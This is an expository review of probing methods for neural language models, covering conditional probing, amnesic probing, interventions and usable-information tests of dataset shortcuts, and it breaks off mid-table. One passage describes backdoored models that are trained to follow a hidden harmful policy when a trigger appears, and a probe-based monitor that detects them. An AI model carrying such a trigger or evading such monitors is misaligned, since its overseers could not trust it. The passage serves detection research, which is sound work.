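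Kunz and Kuhlmann found little support for a natural explanation of the deeper peaks, that deep layers specialise in the tags that the word alone doesn't give away. After conditioning, the rarer tags peaked earlier than the usual ones in four of the seven models. The rarer tags have a later average peak only because of Turkish, where they peak at layer 11 and the usual tags at layer 3. Without Turkish, the averages would be 7.0 for the rarer tags and 8.0 for the usual ones. The score for rarer tags also fell more steeply in the later layers in every model except the Czech and Turkish ones.

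That is some evidence against the claim that contextual information persists, but the two studies measure different things. In the toy corpus introduced at the start, "record" appears three times as a noun and once as a verb. Compared with the best probe on the word type, a perfect contextual vector saves 0.415 bits on each noun and 2 bits on the verb. The nouns account for 38% of the bits saved but add nothing to accuracy, because the word-type probe already tagged them correctly. Splitting tokens by tag and counting correct answers therefore misses part of what context contributes.

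Accuracy on usual tags can rise only on words that the baseline probe mistagged. With 1,000 training sentences, many of these were probably words the probe had rarely or never seen, so some of the deeper peaks for usual tags may reflect how well a layer generalises to new words. The gains on these tags are also small, so minor differences in accuracy can move the peak by several layers.

### What each layer adds to the one before

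Kunz and Kuhlmann mainly wanted to know where a property first appears. They argued that the layer with the most accessible information is not necessarily the layer that produced it. Tenney and colleagues had reported in 2019 that the best BERT layers for different tasks follow the order of a traditional language-processing pipeline, starting with parts of speech and ending with coreference. In such a pipeline, the part-of-speech tagger is the step that adds the tags, even if later steps also use them.

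They therefore replaced the input layer with the previous layer as the baseline:

Acc([layer i; layer i − 1]) − Acc(layer i − 1)

By this measure, most of the gains came from the first three of the twelve layers. They supplied about 76% of the total gain for both groups of tags, 67% for heads and 61% for heads of heads, compared with the 25% they would have supplied if all layers had contributed equally. For rarer tags, the first layer alone, where the network can first use context, supplied 35%. Kunz and Kuhlmann concluded that the features most useful to the probes may be surprisingly shallow.

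These shares are fractions of a total that sums only the positive gains. Noise tends to inflate the share of the late layers, because a chance increase there counts as a gain while a chance decrease counts as zero. The early layers may therefore dominate even more than the reported shares show. Information that one layer loses and the next recovers also counts as new. This can happen because residual connections carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output.

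The results also varied widely between models. The first layer's share of the gain for usual tags was 44% in Finnish and 0% in German and Turkish. The first three layers accounted for 79% of the gain for heads in Czech but 27% in Hebrew. Because the models also differ in training data and sometimes in training details, Kunz and Kuhlmann did not attribute the variation to the languages.

Conditioning on the previous layer gave nearly the same results as subtracting its score, presumably because neighbouring layers share so much information that conditioning has little to correct. The choice of method matters more when the baseline is the distant input layer.

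Early gains are compatible with the persistence that Hewitt and colleagues found, because a network can compute a word's part of speech in its first layers and keep it accessible for many more. The two baselines measure different stages of that process. However, some reported layer effects may reflect artefacts of position and training dynamics, according to 2022 work cited in *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026), a study of analogies.

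### Speech models and the reversed probe

In speech, the equivalent of word identity is the set of words in the utterance. In *Wave to Syntax*, Shen, Alishahi and colleagues (2023) used ridge regression to predict the depth of a sentence's syntax tree from each layer of several speech networks, including wav2vec2. As controls, they used the number of words and a bag of words, which lists the words without their order, both alone and joined to the layer's vector.

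The networks encoded tree depth most strongly in the middle to deep layers. Adding the word count to the vector improved the middle layers' predictions enough to beat the bag of words. The researchers concluded from the comparison with the bag of words that most of the syntactic information is tied to the words themselves. Comparing separate scores can't establish that, because a layer could match the bag of words' score while holding different information about the tree. The probes that received both inputs are better suited to the question.

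In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) reversed the usual direction of probing by predicting the vectors of BERT and wav2vec2 from known features of the text or recording. They then removed one group of features and measured how much more of the vectors' variance was left unexplained. One group was lexical (fastText embeddings) and another was syntactic, including part of speech and dependency label. Removing either group made the predictions worse at every layer, and removing the lexical group had a larger effect.

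With unrestricted predictors, both directions would test the same thing, because conditional mutual information is symmetric. Given the word, the vector adds as much information about the tag as the tag adds about the vector. With linear predictors, the results can differ. In a wav2vec2 model tuned to recognise speakers, an ordinary probe could still predict speech sounds from the top layers fairly well, although the sounds explained almost none of the variance in those layers.

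The BERT result is weaker evidence for part of speech than it appears, because the syntactic group also included the word's position in the sentence and the sentence's length. BERT receives each token's position as part of its input, so some of the syntactic group's contribution could come from position. Removing only part of speech would have tested its contribution more directly.

### Current language models

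No one appears to have directly repeated the 2021 experiment on a current language model, with the same properties and conditioning on the input layer, but recent studies cover parts of it. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a linear probe can identify the token very well from the earliest layers, but that its accuracy does not decline steadily with depth. The correction from conditioning may therefore not grow steadily with depth either. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) trained linear and MLP probes on each layer to predict a word's base form and its inflection. Adding the input embedding to this design would show whether the 2021 pattern depends on the probe family.

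The closest comparison of layers with the input is for emphasis. In *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) used audiobook recordings in which an automatic procedure had labelled every word with one of three levels of emphasis. A linear probe predicted the level with 66.7% accuracy from the best layer of Qwen3.8 27B, a language model with about 28 billion parameters, and with 62.9% accuracy from its embedding layer. Predicting each word's most frequent level was 62.0% accurate.

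A gain much larger than 3.8 points is hard to achieve from text alone. Two people reading the same text agreed on only 63.8% of the labels, and the best text system in the study, a fine-tuned network, reached 68.8%. The probe's gain was almost two thirds of the difference between the embedding layer's score and that system's.

This is still a baselined score, but Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also compared occurrences of the same word. They took 948 word types that readers emphasised in some places and not in others. Averaged over the types, the probe on the model's contextual vectors ranked an emphasised occurrence above an unemphasised one 69% of the time, while the probe on the embedding layer did so 52% of the time, close to guessing. Word identity is the same for every occurrence of a type, so the difference must come almost entirely from context.

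Unlike ELMo and RoBERTa, left-to-right models represent each word without using the text after it. Repeating the experiment with part of speech would also require accounting for this. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis gave the models each sentence twice and probed the second copy, accuracy on the three levels rose by 0.8 to 1.2 points. A low conditional score for part of speech could therefore mean that the words needed to determine it come later in the sentence, rather than that the layer has lost the information.

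## 2018 to 2026: whether the network uses what a probe finds

A probe score, even a conditional one, cannot show that a network uses a property, because the score is calculated without the network's output. Since 2018, researchers have tested whether networks use a property by altering representations and by training networks on tasks in which the property cannot help. These experiments suggest that networks use some of the properties that probes find, and that others do not affect the output.

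A probe can get the highest possible score on a property that the network does not use. Suppose a representation has two numbers. The first is +1 for nouns and −1 for verbs. The second is +1 after a determiner such as "the" and −1 everywhere else, and the network computes its output from this second number alone. A linear probe can tag every noun and verb correctly from the first number. The conditional score, with the word type as baseline, is also as high as it can be, because the first number shows whether each ambiguous word is a noun or a verb. Yet setting the first number to zero for every token would not change the output.

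### Moving a state along the probe's gradient

An early experiment of this kind tested number agreement, the rule that a singular subject takes a singular verb. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) tested a two-layer LSTM language model on 41 English sentences with at least three words between subject and verb. Each sentence also had nine nonsense variants, made by replacing its words with random ones of the same grammatical kind. The model passed if it gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one.

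Giulianelli and colleagues first trained probes to predict the verb's number from the model's internal states. Probes on the second layer's memory cell averaged 91% accuracy for sentences the model got right and 65% for those it got wrong. In the sentences it got wrong, the probes were already less accurate at the subject, before any misleading noun had appeared, so the researchers intervened there.

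1. They ran the model up to the subject and stopped it.
2. They applied a probe to each layer's hidden state and memory cell, and compared its prediction with the correct number.
3. They changed each state h slightly, in the direction that reduced the probe's error fastest: h′ = h − 0.5 × ∂error/∂h.
4. They let the model read the rest of the sentence from the altered states.

For a linear probe with weights w and cross-entropy error, the gradient is (p − y)w, where p is the predicted probability of a plural and y is 1 for a plural and 0 for a singular. The state therefore moves along w, and further when the probe's prediction is more wrong.

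The intervention raised accuracy from 78.1% to 85.4% on the original sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on the nonsense ones. After "An official estimate issued in 2003", the model had given "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests". The intervention reversed this while hardly affecting the probabilities of the words between the subject and the verb. The model's general ability to predict text also changed little.

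Giulianelli and colleagues concluded that probes can find features the network uses. The result supports this, though the gains were only three more of the 41 original sentences and 18 more of the 369 variants. The gains also don't mean that the model became better at grammar, because step 2 supplies the correct answer. The experiment tests whether the states along the probe's direction influence the verb, and they appear to.

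### Training on data where the property cannot help

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether networks encode only what their task requires. If they do, a probe should fail to detect a property that is useless for the task. They used natural language inference, in which a network reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

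They built control datasets by keeping only the pairs from MultiNLI, a large inference dataset, in which the property has one fixed value. For tense, both main verbs had to be in the past, which left 69,652 of the 392,702 training pairs. Two further datasets had only singular subjects or only singular objects. Since the property never varies, it can't help a network choose between the three answers. (A control task, by contrast, keeps the network and randomises the probe's labels.)

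For comparison, they trained the same kinds of network on equally large samples of ordinary MultiNLI data. They then froze all the networks and trained MLP probes to predict the property from the sentence vectors. The probes' training and test sets shared no relevant words, so the probes could not succeed by memorising them. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The table shows probe accuracy for two of the four architectures, both bidirectional LSTMs.

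| Network | Training data | Tense (%) | Subject number (%) | Object number (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the word states | Ordinary | 82.9 | 79.5 | 76.1 |
| Average of the word states | Control | 82.8 | 78.8 | 75.5 |
| Last state only | Ordinary | 80.4 | 81.5 | 72.7 |
| Last state only | Control | 78.4 | 78.9 | 72.8 |

Averaged over the four architectures and three properties, probes scored only 0.8 points lower on the control networks. The probes' success therefore depended little on whether the task needed the property.

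Much of the probing accuracy came from the GloVe word embeddings the networks started with, which already carry information about tense and number. When Ravichander and colleagues used random starting embeddings and the full ordinary training set, probing accuracy for tense in the averaging network fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. But even with random embeddings, probing accuracy was about the same for control and ordinary networks trained on equal amounts of data, between 61% and 71% across all the properties.

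The controls were imperfect because the automatic rules for choosing sentences agreed with the probing benchmark's own labels only 88% to 89% of the time, so some sentences probably had the wrong tense or number. An artificial task avoids this problem. A network had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and half the strings, chosen at random, had a "c" inserted somewhere after the first letter. The "c" was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could detect it well above chance. Smaller networks kept less of this information and solved the task just as well, so spare capacity may be one reason that networks retain information the task doesn't require.

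### Amnesic probing

Neither experiment measures how much a trained network depends on a property. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tried to measure this in *Amnesic Probing* by removing the property from BERT's vectors and checking how much worse BERT became at predicting words.

The removal starts with an ordinary linear probe. For a property with two values, the probe has a single direction of weights, w, and the projection subtracts the part of each vector h that lies along it:

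h̃ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

If h = (2, 1) and w = (1, 1), then h · w = 3 and ‖w‖² = 2, so h̃ = (0.5, −0.5). Every projected vector has w · h̃ = 0, so this probe now makes the same prediction for every token. With more than two labels, the projection removes one direction per label. A new probe may still find the property in the remaining directions, so Elazar and colleagues repeated the two steps until a linear probe did at most one point better than always choosing the most common label. This procedure is called iterative nullspace projection.

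Removing directions from a vector can damage it whatever those directions contain, so Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions as a control. The table gives the results for BERT's final layer when the word BERT must identify is visible in the input. Without any intervention, BERT identifies that word about 94% of the time.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Most common label (%) | Directions removed, of 768 | Word prediction after random removal (%) | After removing the property (%) |
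|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of a property that is extractable but unused. Probes predict them about 25 points more accurately than always guessing the most common label, yet removing this information from BERT's representations does not harm word prediction. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use this information only in earlier layers. By contrast, removing coarse part-of-speech tags lowers word-prediction accuracy by 28 points more than removing the same number of random directions.

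The result for dependency labels is much weaker than the 87-point fall in word-prediction accuracy suggests, because the procedure removed 96% of the dimensions and random removal alone accounts for 82 of those points. When BERT had to predict hidden words from context, the procedure removed a nominal 820 directions from vectors that have only 768 dimensions. Accuracy then fell to 4.67% whether the removal targeted dependency labels or was random, so this test cannot distinguish dependency information from everything else in the vector.

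Elazar and colleagues also report almost no rank correlation between a property's probe accuracy and its importance for word prediction. This is weak evidence because it covers only six properties, and the result depends on counting the whole loss for dependency labels. If importance is instead the loss beyond that from random removal, the figures in the table give a correlation of about 0.58, which is still too uncertain to establish a relationship. The phrase boundaries are better evidence than the correlation that probe accuracy is a poor guide to importance.

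BERT's errors provide more specific evidence. Removing coarse part of speech cut its accuracy on hidden determiners from 82% to 17% and on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. Random removal left accuracy on determiners at 84%. Without part-of-speech information, BERT often put content words where function words belonged, such as "rotate" for "and". It replaced 3,982 of 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks with nouns or verbs, up from 200 before the removal. This is what one would expect if BERT relied on a word's category to predict it.

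The layers where a property mattered also differed from those where it was easy to extract. For visible words, a probe could predict coarse part of speech with over 80% accuracy from every layer, but removing that information did the most harm at layer 11. For hidden words, removing it did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes did well only in the last layers. Scores across layers, whether raw or conditional, such as those for ELMo and RoBERTa, therefore can't be used to locate where a network relies on a property.

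### Removal depends on the probe

Amnesic probing uses a probe to decide what to remove, so mistakes in the probe lead to mistakes in the removal. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) made conditions as favourable as possible for a probe to learn only the features of the intended property. The trained probe still gave some weight to other features.

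Suppose that, in the two-number example, nouns and verbs are equally common and the two numbers agree for 90% of tokens, because nouns often follow determiners. A linear probe with a heavy penalty on large weights will weight the two numbers in a ratio of about 1 to 0.8, since the second number's correlation with the tag is 0.8. The projection then removes the direction (1, 0.8).

| Token | Share (%) | Before projection | After projection |
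|---|---|---|---|
| Noun after a determiner | 45 | (+1, +1) | (−0.10, +0.12) |
| Verb elsewhere | 45 | (−1, −1) | (+0.10, −0.12) |
| Noun elsewhere | 5 | (+1, −1) | (+0.88, −1.10) |
| Verb after a determiner | 5 | (−1, +1) | (−0.88, +1.10) |

The network's output depends only on the second number, which has shrunk from 1 to 0.12 for most tokens. If the output is a softmax probability with a weight of 4 on that number, the probability falls from 0.98 to 0.62 for a noun after a determiner. A researcher using amnesic probing would wrongly conclude that the network relies on part of speech.

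Removing linear information is much weaker than removing all information about the property. A linear probe, measured in bits, can no longer do better than guessing, because the average vector is now (0, 0) for both tags. But all four kinds of token still have different vectors, so an MLP probe could separate nouns from verbs perfectly.

Elazar and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and their results show signs of the second. After they removed coarse part of speech from the representations of visible words in one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers came within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy. The later layers had evidently recovered much of the property from what the linear procedure left behind.

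To test for the first problem, they gave the correct labels back as extra inputs and retrained the final layer. Word prediction recovered fully for coarse part of speech, but only to 74% for dependency labels. They took full recovery as evidence that the removal had been specific. Some of the recovery may instead come from the retraining, which could teach the final layer to make better use of the remaining directions.

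Other methods of intervention have different safeguards. Belinkov describes a method by Feder and colleagues (2021) that trains the network itself to lose one property, while a second classifier helps it keep another property that might otherwise disappear too. This protects only the properties that researchers think to name. Activation patching replaces deletion with a swap. The researchers take the part of one input's vector that lies along the probe's direction and put it into the vector of another input:

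h₂′ = h₂ + ((h₁ − h₂) · w / ‖w‖²) w

If the output for the second input moves towards the output for the first, something along this direction affects the output. A swap avoids leaving the vector with no value in that direction, but it doesn't solve the problem of correlated features. In the example, swapping from a noun after a determiner into a verb elsewhere turns (−1, −1) into about (1.20, 0.76). The second number changes sign, which changes the output even though the output never depended on part of speech. Choosing two inputs that differ only in the property reduces this risk. A swap from (+1, +1) into (−1, +1) leaves the second number positive, so the highest-scoring answer stays the same.

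The 2018 gradient step also moves states along the probe's weights, so the same objection applies to it. A successful intervention shows that the network uses a direction, but researchers need separate evidence that the direction represents the named property rather than a correlate of it.

An intervention that leaves the output unchanged is also ambiguous. The 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that a network may have a second copy of the information or another way of reaching the same answer. Unchanged output therefore shows that the network can work without the removed information, but not that it normally ignores that information.

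Belinkov's review contrasts the 2018 and 2020 intervention studies, since the first concluded that probes find features the network uses and the second concluded that they do not always do so. These conclusions are compatible because number agreement and phrase boundaries are different properties, and a network could use one without using the other.

### Extractability as a goal in its own right

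Hewitt accepts that probing does not show that a network uses what the probe finds, but denies that it always needs to. The essay on conditional probing illustrates this with an imaginary box that solves hard logic puzzles. Solving a puzzle means assigning true or false to each variable in a formula so that the formula is true. The box prints "blep" or "fren" for each variable. A coin toss when the box was built decided which word means true, and nobody knows the result.

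The box does almost all the difficult work, and a simple decoder can turn its output into a solution. Hewitt argues that neural representations are often like this. A network "knows" whatever is easier to predict from its representations than from a baseline such as the input, even if someone else supplies the decoder.

Whether it matters that a network uses a property depends on what people do with the network afterwards. Someone who relies on BERT's own word predictions needs to know what those predictions depend on. But developers may feed vectors from a middle layer into another system, or train the whole network further for a new task. A property that BERT ignores when predicting words could become important in either case, and a study of its original output would miss it. Ravichander and colleagues, among the strongest critics of inferring use from probes, also accept that probing is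 informative when the representations will serve later tasks.

The argument is strongest when the later system receives the frozen vectors, because a probe is then a small version of that system. It is weaker when the network is trained further, because training changes the vectors, and the evidence on that case is mixed. Belinkov reports that Lovering and colleagues (2021) found that a property with a shorter description length was more likely to be reflected in a model's predictions. But Tamkin and colleagues (2020) found that probe scores for different layers did not match how much those layers mattered when the network was trained further on the same task. Belinkov also found few cases in which probing had led to better systems. One was a question-answering network that processes the question and the passage separately in its lower layers, because earlier probing had linked lower layers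 to local patterns.

### When a probe does better than the model's answers

Researchers can compare what a probe extracts from a large language model with the model's own answers. Schumacher, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) did this in *Prompting Underestimates LLM Capability for Time Series Classification*, using numerical series such as recordings of muscle activity and human movement. They tested three models that accept text and images, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Each prompt contained a series, shown as digits, a plot or both, and a multiple-choice question about its class. They then trained linear probes on each layer's vector for the last token of the same prompts.

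The table gives the average F1 score over six datasets. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a class's members that a predictor finds with the share of its identifications that are correct. Choosing classes at random scored about 0.30.

| Network | Prompting, digits and plot | Probe, digits and plot | Probe, digits only | Probe, plot only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.15 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
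| Mistral | 0.26 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Qwen | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Random weights | not reported | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.17 |

The gap between prompting and probing is large, and the wording of the prompt doesn't explain it. Across ten rephrasings of each prompt, the best and worst scores differed by 0.09 on average, and adding two worked examples didn't help. Schumacher and colleagues concluded that the models represent far more about the series than their answers show.

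The random-weight network makes this conclusion much less secure. With digits and a plot, its probe scored 0.58, only 0.03 to 0.09 below the trained models. On the muscle recordings, Llama scored 0.18 with prompting and 1.00 with a probe, but the random network's probe scored 0.93. With digits alone, the random network scored slightly higher than Llama. Most of the gap between prompting and probing therefore reflects what a classifier can learn from labelled examples with almost any encoding of the series. The prompted model received no such training.

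The plots are better evidence that training contributed something. A probe on the random network's vectors learned nothing useful, while probes on the trained models' vectors scored between 0.60 and 0.68. But Schumacher and colleagues warn against treating the probes' success as evidence of reasoning about time, because simple features such as the range of values or a steady trend could explain it. They also tested only one random network.

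If the goal is a classifier, it doesn't matter that the prompted model fails to use the information, and Hewitt's defence applies. The practical comparison is with other classifiers, and the best specialised one in the study averaged 0.79.

### The limit as researchers now state it

*Understanding AI from the Inside* treats it as settled that a model may not use information present in its representations. It recommends using probes to establish that information is present, compare layers, audit a representation for sensitive information, and suggest hypotheses for causal tests. It advises against using a probe's success to claim that a model relies on a property, or a probe's failure to claim that the property is absent.

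A model can use information that a probe cannot predict better than chance, contrary to a remark in *Amnesic Probing*. The remark would be true only if the probe could compute everything that the network's later layers can. For example, a linear probe would miss a property that depends on whether two numbers differ, but later nonlinear layers could still use it.

The survey also describes a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) whose only aim was detection. They studied language models that researchers had trained to behave normally until a trigger, such as a particular year, appeared in the input, and then to follow a hidden harmful policy. They computed a direction by taking the difference between the model's average vectors for yes and no answers to questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous. Scores along this direction separated triggered from untriggered inputs with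 an AUROC above 0.99.

A monitor of this kind can be useful even if the model never uses the direction it reads, provided the direction remains correlated with the behaviour on new inputs. The survey nevertheless lists judging a model's safety from probe results as an inappropriate use. The two positions are compatible if a positive result prompts further investigation and a negative result is not treated as evidence that the model is safe.

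## 2022 to 2026: ruling out known cues in datasets and large language models

Hewitt and colleagues conditioned on word identity, but the baseline can be any known cue, meaning a feature that predicts the label without being the property of interest. For example, if readers tend to prefer the longer of two answers, a classifier can predict their choice from length alone. Since 2022, researchers have measured usable information to look for such cues in datasets. Researchers studying large language models have more often scored the cue and the representation separately or changed the training data. A conditional probe would have answered some questions these studies left open.

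### The usable information in one example

V-information is an average over many examples. In 2022 Ethayarajh and colleagues defined a version for a single example with input x and label y, which Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024), in *Data Checklist*, restate as

PVI(x → y) = −log₂ g[∅](y) + log₂ g′[x](y)

PVI stands for pointwise V-information. Here g is the predictor in V with the lowest expected loss without the input, and g′ is the one with the lowest expected loss with it. PVI is the number of bits by which the input reduces the loss on this example's correct label. Its average over all examples is the V-information.

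In the toy corpus of "record", "song" and "sing", the input is the word type and the label is the tag. Without an input, the best predictor gives each tag a probability of ½.

| Token | Number of tokens | Probability of correct tag without input | With word type | PVI (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| song, noun | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| sing, verb | 3 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| record, noun | 3 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 0.585 |
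| record, verb | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | −1 |

The average over the eight tokens is 0.594 bits, the same as the V-information calculated earlier for a family that can treat each word separately. The value for the verb "record" is negative because all four tokens of "record" have the same word type, so the predictor can't distinguish them. Raising the noun's probability to ¾ helps on the three nouns and hurts on the verb. Estimation error is not involved, since every probability in the table is exact. Optional ignorance allows negative values for single tokens because it guarantees only that the best predictor with the input does at least as well on average as the best one without it.

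An example's PVI also depends on the rest of the dataset, as Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) point out in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*. Without the three tokens of "sing", only one token in five would be a verb. Knowing the word type would then raise the probability of the correct tag for the verb "record" from 1/5 to 1/4, and its PVI would be +0.32 bits.

### Testing a dataset for shortcuts

Zhang and colleagues used V-information to test whether a dataset has an easy shortcut. As predictors, they fine-tuned complete language models, usually T5-base, on the text itself, without using frozen representations. For each suspected cue, they split the text into an attribute, such as its length, and a complement, which is everything else. They then estimated five quantities, each with two opposite tests, one that passes if the value is above a tolerance of 0.01 bits and one that passes if it is below.

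The table shows all five for SHP, a dataset of 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments in which the comment with more upvotes counts as the preferred one. The attribute is the difference in length between the two comments. To make the complement, Zhang and colleagues repeated the shorter comment until it was as long as the longer one.

| Input | Already known | V-information (bits) | What a value near zero would mean |
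|---|---|---|---|
| Both comments | nothing | 0.117 | The model can learn nothing from the dataset |
| Length difference | nothing | 0.066 | Length is no help |
| Comments of equal length | nothing | 0.031 | Nothing is left to learn without length |
| Both comments | length difference | 0.069 | Length alone is enough |
| Both comments | comments of equal length | 0.073 | Length is redundant |

Conditioning on length works as in conditional probing. The comments provide 0.069 bits beyond what the length difference provides, so length alone is not enough to solve the dataset. With the lengths equalised, the model can still extract 0.031 bits, about a quarter of what it gets from the original comments. Some of that may still come from length, because a comment with repeated text must have been the shorter one.

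The length difference and the comments together provide 0.066 + 0.069 = 0.135 bits, more than the 0.117 bits from the comments alone, even though the comments already determine the lengths. T5 apparently uses length better when it receives it as a separate input. Subtracting the two separate scores would give 0.117 − 0.066 = 0.051 bits, which is 0.018 bits less than the 0.069 bits the comments add to length.

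Together, the two measurements with equalised lengths imply that the equalised and original comments provide 0.031 + 0.073 = 0.104 bits, which is 0.013 bits less than the original comments alone. An extra input cannot lower the exact V-information, so at least one of these estimates must be wrong. The discrepancy is larger than the tolerance, so verdicts close to 0.01 bits are unreliable. All the length results are well above 0.01 bits, but Zhang and colleagues also rejected the rarity of a comment's words as a useful cue based on a measurement of 0.006 bits.

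In two older datasets the cues were much stronger. In SNLI, a natural language inference dataset, the words shared by the two sentences of a pair provide 0.289 of the 0.969 bits that T5 can extract, although the answer should depend mainly on the words that differ. In a dataset of tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither, a list of offensive words provides 0.563 of 0.649 bits. Offensive words should help with this task, but it is worrying that the rest of the tweet adds so little. The test for whether these words are enough has a different result at a tolerance of 0.1 bits than at 0.01 bits.

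Zhang and colleagues also used the PVI of individual examples to choose training data. From a set of about 43,000 human judgements on how harmless a model's replies were, they removed the examples with negative PVI and trained Mistral-7B on the remaining 35,000. The model gave the preferred reply the higher probability in 64.6% of test pairs, compared with 60.4% after training on all the data and 60.7% after removing examples at random. On UltraFeedback, a dataset of preferences scored by GPT-4, removing almost half of the pairs changed this accuracy by only half a point.

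However, a negative value doesn't prove that a label is wrong. In the toy corpus, this filter would remove the correctly labelled verb "record" and leave a dataset in which "record" is always a noun.

### Text written for machine readers

Frey and Ethayarajh used pointwise V-information to find out whether online sellers have begun to write in a way that suits AI agents. They analysed more than six million listings on Etsy, a marketplace for independent sellers.

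1. GPT-5-mini decided whether to select or pass over a listing, as a stand-in for ChatGPT.
2. Frey and Ethayarajh fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict this decision, once with the text of the listing and once without it. They trained separate pairs of models for listings from before and after the release of ChatGPT.
3. They calculated the PVI of held-out listings and used a regression to compare the two periods.

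After the release, the listings had 0.143 bits more usable information about the decision, over 40% of the largest possible increase. A study with human readers found little or no change in the information people could use. Text that makes a rejection easier to predict also adds usable information, so the 0.143-bit increase doesn't mean that the agent selected more products.

The increase persisted when Frey and Ethayarajh added attributes of the product and seller to the regression. The regression compares the PVIs of similar listings, but each PVI still includes whatever the text reveals about the product and seller. Conditional V-information would instead condition on these attributes by giving them to both predictors, so it would measure only the information the text adds beyond the attributes.

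### Comparing the representation with the cue alone

The most direct check on a probe of a large language model is to train a second classifier on a known cue and subtract its score from the probe's. This is baselined probing with the cue, rather than a non-contextual embedding, as the baseline. The exact conditional score is never lower than the baselined one, so a clearly positive difference is evidence that the representation adds something the baseline classifier could not get from the cue. A difference near zero is inconclusive, because the representation may add useful information while losing part of the cue.

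In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) studied what models do when two instructions conflict. For example, the developer's system message may ask for JSON while the user asks for plain prose. They wrote 41 such conflicts and ran each with either instruction in the system message. They also varied the wording of both messages and the task. They then used a linear probe on the vector of the prompt's last token to predict which instruction the model would follow.

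On Llama-3.1-8B, the best probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.97, where guessing gives 0.5. A logistic regression given only metadata, without the model's vectors, scored 0.80. The metadata recorded which conflict it was, how each message was worded, and which instruction came from the system. It therefore accounts for 30 of the probe's 47 percentage points above guessing. Comparing the probe only with probes trained on shuffled labels, which scored between 0.494 and 0.498, would overstate the evidence for an internal signal.

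| Model | Metadata, logistic | Vectors, logistic | Vectors, mass-mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

The mass-mean probe's direction is the difference between the average vectors of the two classes, corrected here for how the vectors' components vary together. Balp-Straffon and colleagues report a gain of 17 points for Llama when they compare this probe with a logistic regression baseline. When the probe and the baseline both use logistic regression, the gain is 12 points for Llama, 14 for Qwen and 9 for gpt-oss.

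The metadata baseline may also be too weak. Suppose a model always chooses prose over JSON and "Hello" over "Greetings" as an opening, whichever side requests them. Whether it follows the system or the user then depends on the combination of conflict and direction. A logistic regression that gives each conflict one weight and the direction another cannot represent this, just as a linear probe cannot compute an exclusive-or. A lookup table with an entry for each of the 82 combinations could represent it. Without that comparison, part of the 12 points may reflect fixed preferences between instructions, which the metadata already determine.

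A conditional probe would take both the metadata and the vector as input, and its score would measure how much the vector improves on the metadata alone. If the metadata entered as separate features, the probe would have the same weakness as the subtraction, so the baseline would have to include combinations of those features.

The opposite problem arises when the cue alone nearly solves the task. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the last-layer vectors of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. Accuracy was above 98% for every model and dataset. They then trained Naive Bayes classifiers using only counts of words and short word sequences in the same prompts. These scored between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%.

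The datasets therefore can't show whether the vectors encode harmfulness or only the vocabulary of harmful prompts. Equal scores also don't prove that the two classifiers use the same cues. A conditional probe would hardly help, because a baseline with 99% accuracy leaves at most one percentage point to gain. The solution is to use data in which the vocabulary no longer predicts the label.

Wang and colleagues partly addressed this by testing the probes on new datasets. They trained each probe on harmless prompts from Alpaca and harmful prompts from one of two collections. The probes' accuracy ranged from 0% to 43% on prompts from HarmBench and AdvBench, all of them harmful, and from 79% to 95% on Dolly, which contains only harmless prompts.

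These probes would be poor detectors, but their near-zero accuracies exaggerate how much information was lost. Each new test set contains only one class, so a probe that labels every unfamiliar prompt harmless gets 0% accuracy on HarmBench and 100% on Dolly. Such a probe could still give harmful prompts higher scores than harmless ones, with both below its threshold. Calculating the AUROC on a mixture of HarmBench and Dolly would show whether this happened.

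In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) tested both the probe and its baseline on new data. They used 6,049 essays in seven languages to predict language learners' proficiency on the European scale (A1 to C2). They trained linear and MLP probes on vectors from seven embedding models. The baseline, a set of decision trees, received only each essay's length, average sentence length and average word length.

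The score was quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises each error by the square of its size. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The baseline's scores below are calculated from the differences that Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan report.

| Test essays | Length features | Average probe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
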